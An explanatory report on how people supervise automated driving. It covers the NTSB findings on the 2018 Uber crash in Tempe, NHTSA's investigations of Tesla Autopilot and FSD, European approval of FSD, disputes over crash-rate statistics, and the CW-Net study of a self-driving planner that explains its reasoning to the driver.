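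## The 2018 Uber crash and the limits of a supervising driver

The Dutch trial train carried a safety driver in case its detector failed, and Uber used the same safeguard when it tested self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of those cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and the operator in the driver's seat was looking down.

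In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records. Uber intended the car, a modified Volvo, to drive mapped routes without help, which would be SAE Level 4. The system was unfinished, so Uber employed operators to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

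### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at 44 mph on a dry, lit road when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately standing still and along the left lane |
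| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane: emergency recognised |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. An object classified as "other" was assigned no goal, so the system treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's past positions. The one position left couldn't show movement, so the system repeatedly treated Herzberg as stationary. When the classification stayed the same for a moment, the system assumed she was travelling along the lane beside the car's. Neither prediction accounted for her walking across the lanes.

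The software also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the movement of someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber trained its operators to look out for people crossing this way, so it knew that they did. The route was inside the system's operational design domain (ODD), but the software was not properly designed to handle these crossings, which happened there regularly.

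The system planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. The software did not allow hard braking merely to soften a crash it couldn't prevent, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

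Holding back the brakes made the crash worse, but braking earlier within the software's limits would probably not have prevented it. The software capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching the cap from a steady speed would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left before impact. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. The 4.4 seconds of wrong predictions mattered more. Uber later simulated the crash with software that kept an object's history and allowed for jaywalking, and the simulated car braked in time. The simulation shows that these changes address the Tempe crash, but it doesn't show how the software would handle other unexpected situations.

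### The safeguards Uber had removed

Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving, because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber solved both technical problems after the crash and left Volvo's systems on.

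Until autumn 2017, each Uber car carried a second operator who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and gave both jobs to the driver so that it could run more cars. The driver then had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice a lapse in attention. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

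A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the Tempe operator before the crash. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the lap before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

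### Cause and responsibility

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

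The NTSB recommended that the federal road safety regulator require every company testing self-driving cars to submit a safety report, and evaluate the reports. It wanted Arizona to have experts approve each company's plans before testing, including its plans for dealing with inattentive operators, and it wanted other states encouraged to do the same. It also told Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

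An Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide and pleaded not guilty (DW, *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash*, 2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a second phone, and argued that without a second employee in the car, a crash had been only a matter of time.

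The commentary site Visual Expert argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by blaming the operator after documenting how badly people supervise automation. This criticism is partly fair, because Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones and so had good reason to expect that some would not be watching when they needed to take over. But the operator was streaming a show, which is more than a lapse of concentration and which Uber had forbidden.

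### Why watching a reliable system is hard

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in factories and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Operators' manual skills fade from lack of use, but a failure is likely to demand more skill than usual. They also lack a current picture of what is happening. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls, to get a feel for the process.

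Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response. If such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the process should not, in her view, be built. Uber's system instead delayed its automatic response by one second at the most urgent moment and relied on a person to act.

Bainbridge also pointed out that people can check a computer's decisions in detail only if it makes them by methods and at a speed that people can follow. The tablet in the Tempe car displayed the route and the car's movement but not the software's changing classifications, so even an attentive operator could not have learned from it that the software had interpreted the scene wrongly.

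Attention also declines during dull tasks. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for rare double steps, and they missed more of them as time went on. Bainbridge concluded that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. *Underload on the Road* puts most of the decline in the first 15 minutes, and *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 per cent in 30 minutes. A fall of that size is serious when the person watching is the last safeguard, but it doesn't make watching impossible. The researcher Peter Hancock has argued that the decline comes largely from artificial laboratory tasks. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* replies that it also appears in surveillance work and in realistic studies of automated driving.

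Trust in the automation probably explains the Tempe crash better than declining attention, which can't be the full explanation because the show was already streaming when the car reached the public road. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. In a 1993 experiment cited by the NTSB, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do several simulated flight tasks while automation monitored for faults. People noticed far fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they did well in both cases. Giving Uber's operators a second job therefore probably made complacency more likely.

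More reliable software can leave the overall risk unchanged if it makes the operator less attentive. Suppose a car needs the operator to intervene once every 100 miles, and the operator misses 1 per cent of those moments. An improved car needs intervention once every 1,000 miles, but the operator has relaxed and misses 10 per cent. Both cars have one uncorrected failure every 10,000 miles.

Keeping a driver's eyes on the road is not enough either. In 2018, Trent Victor of Volvo Cars and colleagues published three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the driver had to intervene. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit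 the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected their own car to deal with it.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) tested drivers taking control of a simulated car in nine scenarios that combined three traffic densities with three side tasks. It measured reaction time separately from the quality of the takeover, because a driver can grab the wheel quickly and still steer badly. *When Context Dominates* (2026) treats takeover as depending on the combination of the driver's state, the road scene and the kind of distraction, so no single reaction time can show that a driver is an adequate backup.

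### Whether professional drivers can do better

Uber responded to the crash by supervising its safety drivers more closely. When it resumed testing in December 2018, each car again carried two people. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a manager. Drivers could spend no more than four hours of a shift at the wheel and had to take a break after two. All of them had at least 30 hours of new training.

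These measures would have had a good chance of preventing the Tempe crash. The 26.5-second glance on the previous lap would have triggered a report more than 20 minutes before the crash. The operator's last long glance began six seconds before impact, so a chime after three seconds would have sounded three seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, so the operator would have had about one second to look up, understand the scene and start braking.

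There is little evidence that trained drivers do better in general. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. This suggests that the operators and software together avoided causing most kinds of crash, but it does not show how many mistakes the operators caught. After the fatal crash, Uber tested only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, so even a perfect record there would be weak evidence of safety on a 45 mph road at night. The NTSB said only that Uber's changes begin to address the problem.

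In experiments, attention declines within 15 to 30 minutes, and two hours at the wheel is also much longer than that. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* suggests that such messages could help, but a driver may hear every one and still expect the car to brake, as in the Volvo experiments. The strongest argument for professional drivers is that an employer can pair them, rotate them and check their recordings, while private owners of cars with driver assistance have no employer to do this.

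### What the records could explain

Investigators could explain much of the crash because Uber's system worked in separate stages and recorded the result of each. It detected an object, classified it, predicted its path and planned the car's response. The records showed that the system erased its history of Herzberg's movements each time it reclassified her, and engineers could find the rule responsible and change it.

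The NTSB explained the rules that engineers had written much better than it explained how the system recognized objects, which in such systems usually depends on machine learning. It wrote that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no provision for that. It also listed when the system classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, but it did not explain what in the sensor data led to each label.

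Some developers use a single network that maps camera images directly to steering and braking and may not produce a label or a predicted path. If a car with such a network had saved the images, the commands and the exact weights, investigators could replay the scene and get the same commands. They could then edit the images, for example by removing the bicycle or moving the pedestrian to a crosswalk, and see whether the network braked. If it braked only when the bicycle was gone, they would know that the bicycle had affected the decision.

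That would be useful, but it wouldn't reveal a faulty rule that an engineer could delete. Developers would have to add similar scenes to the training data, retrain the network and test whether it had improved without getting worse elsewhere. They could also train it to report the objects it detects and their likely paths, which would give investigators something like the Tempe timeline. But unless the driving commands depend on those reports, the records might show that the network labelled a pedestrian correctly and the car did not brake, without showing why.

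## Tesla's driver assistance and the duty to keep watching

Tesla relies on car owners to watch its driver assistance system, much as Uber relied on paid operators. Tesla's cars are the largest test so far of whether ordinary drivers can act as the safeguard for a neural network.

### What the car does and what the driver must do

Autopilot combines cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla intends Autosteer mainly for motorways. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also follows a route through city streets, stops at traffic lights and makes turns. Both are SAE Level 2 systems, so the person in the driver's seat is legally driving even when they do very little.

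Early versions of FSD used neural networks to recognise the scene and programmers' rules to decide much of how the car responded. With version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla switched to a network trained end to end, which learns to turn camera images directly into driving commands. According to Tesla's release notes, the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. Engineers can't correct written rules in such a network, as Uber's engineers did after the Tempe crash. Tesla also can't give drivers a reliable list of the situations in which the network will go wrong, so they have to watch for any kind of mistake.

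Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that drivers using Autosteer must keep their hands on the wheel, pay attention to the road and intervene whenever necessary. For years the car checked this mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, which doesn't show where the driver is looking. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that since 2024 the main check has been a cabin camera that follows the driver's face and eyes. According to Tesla's manual, this check doesn't work in poor light, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes.

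### What investigators found in 956 crashes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after 11 incidents involving parked emergency vehicles. It examined 446 crashes in detail using video, data logs and other records, and relied mostly on Tesla's own accounts for another 510. It also tested the cars and compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems.

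NHTSA set aside 489 of the 956 crashes for reasons such as missing data or another vehicle being at fault. In 111 of the remaining 467, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident while cruise control stayed on. In 145, the car lost grip on a slippery road. In the other 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people.

Investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the frontal crashes, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

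| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

A car at 70 mph travels about 156 metres in five seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 117 metres. An attentive driver would therefore probably have had time to stop in more than half of these crashes. In 82 per cent of the 135 crashes with a record of the driver's response, the driver didn't brake or braked only in the last second.

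These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks. NHTSA concluded that the checks were too weak for such a capable system, and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for this combination. When a driver corrected the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested paused and resumed by themselves. Tesla's design therefore discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA also objected to the name Autopilot, which suggests that the driver is not in control.

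The crash review shows that many drivers failed as a safeguard when they had enough time to act. It can't show how often drivers caught the system's mistakes, because a successful intervention doesn't produce a crash report. It also can't give a crash rate, because Tesla receives automatic reports mostly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes US police record.

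### A recall that added warnings

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, "while not concurring" with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy, a software update, made alerts more prominent, simplified the controls for switching Autosteer on and off, and added checks when drivers used it away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer. By January 2026 almost 99 per cent of the vehicles had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

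It is much less clear whether the update worked. NHTSA opened an inquiry to find out in April 2024, after 20 crashes involving updated vehicles (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Tesla had made part of the remedy optional and easy for drivers to reverse. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that, in NHTSA's tests with the cabin camera covered, the update had not changed how the warnings began.

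Twenty crashes in about four months is a lower rate than in the year to August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds, or roughly 18 a month. But Tesla sent the update to different cars at different times, crash reports arrive late, and neither count is adjusted for distance driven, so the drop is weak evidence that the remedy helped. Digital Trends' timeline from autumn 2026 lists the opening of the inquiry but no result.

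### Failures that leave little time to intervene

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into FSD itself, covering 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries (NHTSA, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). In most, cars ran red lights or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. Several occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

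In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped properly and then set off while the light was still red. A driver who has watched the car stop has good reason to relax. If the car then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 9 metres into the junction in three seconds. Some drivers also complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. NHTSA is therefore asking whether FSD's sudden manoeuvres prevent drivers from supervising it, which is a different failure from a driver looking at a phone.

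The other main inquiry concerns glare, fog and dust. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and FSD now relies entirely on cameras. Tesla added a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which FSD either didn't detect the poor visibility or didn't warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA also believes gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden further crashes.

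Like the driving network, the monitor appears not to be fully explainable, because Tesla trained it on examples. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, sent in July 2026, NHTSA asked how many images of fog, glare and dust the training and test sets contained, and how often the monitor missed bad conditions or raised false alarms. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Fewer or gentler false alarms make a car more pleasant to use, but a driver who is looking elsewhere may not notice a silent yellow message.

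NHTSA also asked Tesla whether each of 15 public statements implied that FSD was more capable than it is. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told a driver who asked about texting while using FSD, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Drivers who believe that will behave quite differently from the constantly attentive driver Tesla describes to regulators.

Two crashes in 2026 involved drivers who said they had been using driver assistance. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reported that a Model 3 in Texas hit a house in June and killed a resident inside. On 13 October, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. Digital Trends reported that the 22-year-old driver said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed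 that FSD was active. If it was, both the driving network and the system that checks the driver's attention failed.

### Who is responsible

In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal 2019 crash, only partly accepting the company's position that the driver is responsible. The driver had been using Autopilot and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. Tesla's share, including punitive damages, came to about $243 million, and a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has also settled a case over a 2023 crash in which a car in FSD mode struck and killed a woman, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group.

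The Florida jury blamed the driver more than the company, so drivers still have a duty to watch the road. But the verdict makes a manufacturer's warnings a weaker defence when the design makes inattention likely. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot had been deceptive, as Senator Markey's office (2026) noted in a letter to NHTSA.

### Approval in Europe

US manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA investigates afterwards. In Europe an authority must first approve the system under UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The regulation requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to give increasingly urgent warnings if not. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop. The manufacturer must also tell drivers what the system can't do,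 and must not describe it in a way that suggests it needs no supervision.

FSD went beyond what Regulation 171 allowed, so Tesla also applied for exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which covers new technology. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted approval for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* states that drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep them ready to take over at once, and must keep their eyes on the road. Sensors check both. A driver who keeps looking away gets warnings and then temporarily loses use of the system.

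The tests were extensive by the standards of vehicle approval. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD. That is about 1.1 million miles, less than the 1.6 million crash-free miles that RAND's method requires to show a crash rate as low as the one reported for US drivers. By June, nearly 40,000 cars in the Netherlands had driven another 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents", though RDW didn't define "relevant". Even with no crashes, 24 million kilometres is only about an eighteenth of the distance needed to show a death rate as low as that of US drivers.

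RDW bases its safety case partly on the driver. It first said that strict monitoring made FSD safer than other driver-assistance systems, and in June it said FSD was "at least as safe". Neither statement compares FSD with a person driving without assistance. RDW has increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly, so it may learn fairly quickly if European drivers stop paying attention.

Eleven more EU countries had accepted the Dutch approval by late November, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Approval across the EU needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, and a committee may vote on 15 December 2026. The 12 countries that already allow the system have only 28.6 per cent of the population. Germany supports approval, and its vote would bring the total to 47.1 per cent, but France reportedly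 won't authorise the system as it stands.

As a concession to German objections, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that Tesla also agreed to cut how far drivers can set the car to exceed the speed limit, from 50 per cent to 10. In December the European Commission confirmed that it wanted further safety changes before approval (Jakobi, 2026, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

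ETSC argues in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* that the vote will decide much more than Tesla's application. An EU approval would oblige the Commission to bring Regulation 171 into line, so every manufacturer could come to offer hands-off driving in towns as normal, with the car starting manoeuvres by itself.

### Tesla's crash rates

Tesla's main argument for FSD is its crash record. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, cars using FSD in the US and Canada had 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles. Tesla has described such results as several times better than the US average.

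Much of the gap may come from the choice of comparison. Senators Markey and Blumenthal, drawing on a Reuters investigation, pointed out that Tesla counted its own crashes when airbags deployed, but took the US average from crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Airbags don't deploy in many crashes that require towing, so the US average includes milder crashes than Tesla's figure does. The safety engineer Philip Koopman also notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average US car is more than 12 years old and lacks many of the safety features of a new car from any manufacturer.

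Road type can also distort the comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that cars crash once every 10 million miles on motorways and once every 2 million in cities, whether FSD or a person is driving. If 80 per cent of FSD miles are on motorways, FSD has 1.8 crashes per 10 million miles. If only 30 per cent of other miles are on motorways, the other cars have 3.8. FSD would seem more than twice as safe, even though its crash rate on each type of road is the same as that of other cars.

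Tesla's *Article 39*, published in support of its European application, makes a better comparison. It compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that had their safety features on, separately for each class of road, which removes most of the difference in road type and vehicle age. Major collisions were 40 to 69 per cent less frequent with FSD, and this is the best evidence in Tesla's favour.

Tesla's comparison of FSD with manual driving doesn't account for when drivers choose to use FSD. A driver may switch it off because snow is falling or a junction looks confusing, so that the most dangerous miles are counted as manual driving. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD is driving the wrong way and the driver takes over but crashes seven seconds later, Tesla counts it as a manual crash.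 The people who use FSD may also differ from those who don't, for example in age.

Tesla could avoid much of this problem by offering free FSD to a randomly chosen half of willing owners and comparing all crashes in the two groups, whether or not FSD was on at the time. The drivers, cars and roads would then be alike on average, and nobody would need to decide whether FSD or the driver was in control in the last few seconds before a crash.

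European regulators have a further reason for caution because much of Tesla's evidence comes from outside Europe. Tesla's dashboard uses nearly two billion miles of driving from 2025, before the Dutch approval, but RDW says the US and European versions of FSD are not comparable. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla showed its disputed statistics to Swedish and Dutch officials. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) gives more recent figures from Europe, reporting 4.1 times fewer crashes than in manually driven Teslas, across 102 million kilometres. These figures are open to the same doubt about when drivers switch FSD on.

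Seven former Tesla workers who labelled video from the cars told Reuters they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them (republished by Carrier Management, 2026). Their work included reviewing failures and near misses, so they know what can go wrong but are poorly placed to judge how often it does.

### What insurance data show

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and a sister organisation examined crash records and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation. In 2024 they reported little evidence that it prevented crashes. Automatic emergency braking, which leaves the person driving except in an emergency, clearly does prevent them. The Nissan and BMW systems were much simpler than FSD, and the data didn't show whether they were on when a crash happened, so the studies can't rule out a benefit from Tesla's system. But the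 studies are independent of any manufacturer, and they don't support the idea that partial automation makes driving safer in general.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rated how well 14 driver assistance systems kept drivers attentive and found 11 poor, including the versions of Autopilot and FSD it tested. In another IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They learned how the attention reminders worked and increasingly timed other activities around them. A system that counts responses to reminders would have recorded these drivers as improving.

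### One error every 10 miles, or every 10,000

Better software changes what the driver experiences as well as how often the car fails. If every error that the driver misses causes a crash,

miles between crashes = miles between errors / share of errors the driver misses.

RAND's figures imply that US drivers have about one reported crash every 530,000 miles. The table shows how well a driver would have to supervise two hypothetical systems to match that rate.

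| | One error every 10 miles | One error every 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a year of 12,000 miles | 1,200 | About 1 |
| Errors the driver can afford to miss | 1 in 53,000 | 1 in 53 |

A driver assistance system that makes several errors a day is exhausting to use, but its driver learns where the errors happen and would not dare to look away. A system that goes months without an error is much easier to use, but it gives the driver almost no reason to watch. By then, the driver has learned from experience that nothing happens when they check a message.

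Expecting drivers to miss no more than one error in 53 may be unrealistic. In the Volvo experiments described earlier, more than a quarter of drivers hit the obstacle after only half an hour of reliable automation. At that rate, the second system would crash about every 36,000 miles, roughly 15 times as often as people driving unaided. Real cars do much better, partly because many errors are harmless and the experiments used an unusually surprising hazard. The calculation still shows why a car that seems almost perfect to its owner can be far too unsafe to leave unwatched.

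The same formula gives the best argument for Tesla. If drivers already miss a quarter of the software's errors, the share they miss can at most quadruple, even if they stop watching entirely, so software that makes ten times fewer errors must reduce crashes overall. People driving alone also fall asleep and look at their phones, and a car that stays in its lane at those moments will prevent some crashes. Driver and system together could therefore be safer than the driver alone even if the driver supervises badly, and Tesla's comparison by road class is consistent with that.

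If that is why FSD is safe, however, most of the safety comes from the network rather than the driver. Regulators would then need to know how often the network would cause a crash if nobody intervened. Tesla's crash rates don't measure this, because they leave out the mistakes that drivers corrected in time.

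## A self-driving car that showed its reasoning to the driver

Tesla's drivers have to catch the network's mistakes without knowing what it is responding to. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional tested whether showing a driver a self-driving car's reasoning would help. They call their method the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. They first posted the work in 2024 and published it in *Nature* in September 2026 as *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*.

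### From 146 paths to a few concepts

CW-Net explains the planner, the part of the system that chooses the car's path. Other software turns the sensor data into a description of the scene, including the objects around the car, and Motional's planner receives this description rather than camera images. The planner generates 146 candidate paths and converts each path *i*, together with the scene, into a list of numbers *zᵢ*. A final layer, *R*, turns that list into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving. The planner learned this scoring from 80 hours of expert driving. The car follows the path with the highest score.

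CW-Net replaces the final layer with two steps:

original planner: score*ᵢ* = *R*(*zᵢ*)
with CW-Net: *cᵢ* = *C*(*zᵢ*), then score*ᵢ* = *R′*(*cᵢ*)

The classifier *C* estimates how strongly each of a set of concepts applies, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The set has eight or ten concepts, depending on the version. The new final layer, *R′*, receives only these estimates. The researchers trained *C* on labelled driving scenes and *R′* to choose the same paths as the original planner, and left the rest of the network unchanged. A dashboard shows the concepts for the chosen path as percentages.

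*Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2024) had already used human-defined concepts to predict driving commands. Kenny and colleagues added concepts to a trained planner and tested the result in a real car.

A heat map can look convincing even when it has little to do with a network's decision. CW-Net has to use its concept scores to choose a path, so Kenny and colleagues call its explanations causally faithful. That description is right for the scores but less certain for their labels, because each score is a number on a continuous scale, and small differences in it could carry information that the label doesn't describe.

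The test results suggest that CW-Net's concept scores may carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. On scenes kept out of training, the classifier found 77 per cent of the true cases of a concept on average, but only 23 per cent of its positive answers were correct. Yet in simulated driving, the planner with CW-Net performed within 1 per cent of the original on every measure. Labels this inaccurate would probably have made the driving worse if the final layer had used the scores only as signs of the named concepts. The "approaching stopped vehicle" score, for example, certainly influences the car, but it may also represent something else.

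### The stop beside a traffic cone

The researchers took the car to a private track with a safety driver, an engineer and a researcher on board. They didn't stage any failures. The car kept stopping at one spot beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the dashboard showed "approaching stopped vehicle" peaking shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead, which suggested a different reason. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, slowing in almost the same way.

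This showed that the driver was wrong, but didn't prove that CW-Net was right. The better evidence for CW-Net is that the final layer has no other input and that, across the track tests, the car tended to slow when this score rose above 50 per cent. It is also unclear why the planner detected a stopped vehicle on an empty stretch of track. Kenny and colleagues think the scene resembled training examples that contained one. If so, an engineer would know which examples to examine, but not which feature of the scene caused the confusion. Motional's Tomov (2026) writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the explanation helped the team resolve the fault.

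In another incident, the car got stuck beside parked vehicles just before a passenger pick-up zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the dashboard showed "close to another vehicle", and the car set off again once the driver moved it further from the parked vehicles. For this concept, the researchers used a simpler version in which the classifier runs beside the original final layer and doesn't affect the path. This design couldn't guarantee that the explanation reflected why the car had stopped, and the evidence for the explanation was that the car set off after being moved.

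A test with a cyclist mattered more for safety. The car stopped for the cyclist every time, which gave the driver good reason to trust it. But "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent, and the driver gradually became more cautious and switched on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the planner wasn't set up to receive information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate emergency braking system had stopped the car, which hid the planner's failure from anyone who watched only what the car did.

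The low reading could also have come from the classifier, which was very poor at recognising cyclists in the earlier tests. A reading near zero can mean either that the planner ignores cyclists or that the classifier can't detect them. Kenny and colleagues argue that an inaccurate concept is often useful because it can reveal what the planner has failed to learn. It did so here, but the driver could not tell from the dashboard which explanation was correct.

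### Two online studies

In the first study, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched videos of the three track incidents. For each one, they chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what the car would do if something changed, such as someone removing the cone. They also rated their confidence. They then watched the same video with CW-Net's percentages added and answered again.

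Eight of the nine Motional staff and 27 of the 30 other participants improved their understanding of the car's behaviour. Kenny and colleagues counted it as an improvement if someone switched from the wrong reason to the right one, became more confident in the right one, or became less confident in the wrong one. People whose understanding improved also tended to make better predictions. But the study had no comparison group, and participants had only two reasons to choose from, so a high percentage beside a concept almost gave away the answer.

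The second study did have a comparison group. Kenny and colleagues recruited 100 people online and analysed the answers of 99. Of these, 51 saw CW-Net's concepts and 48 saw the car's speed and steering. Each person watched 12 clips from public roads in Las Vegas, half of which showed surprising behaviour, such as braking for no visible reason. After each clip the screen went blank and they answered six questions with two options each. Four questions were about what information the car was using, one about why it was acting as it did, and one about what it would do if something changed.

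The table gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive number means the group with CW-Net did better.

| Question | Surprising clips | Ordinary clips |
|---|---|---|
| What information is the car using? | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Why is it doing that? | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| What would it do if something changed? | 0.61 | −0.14 |

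If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.61 means that a random person from the CW-Net group would predict better than a random person from the other group about two-thirds of the time. The larger effects are less impressive because the dashboard displayed much of what those questions covered.

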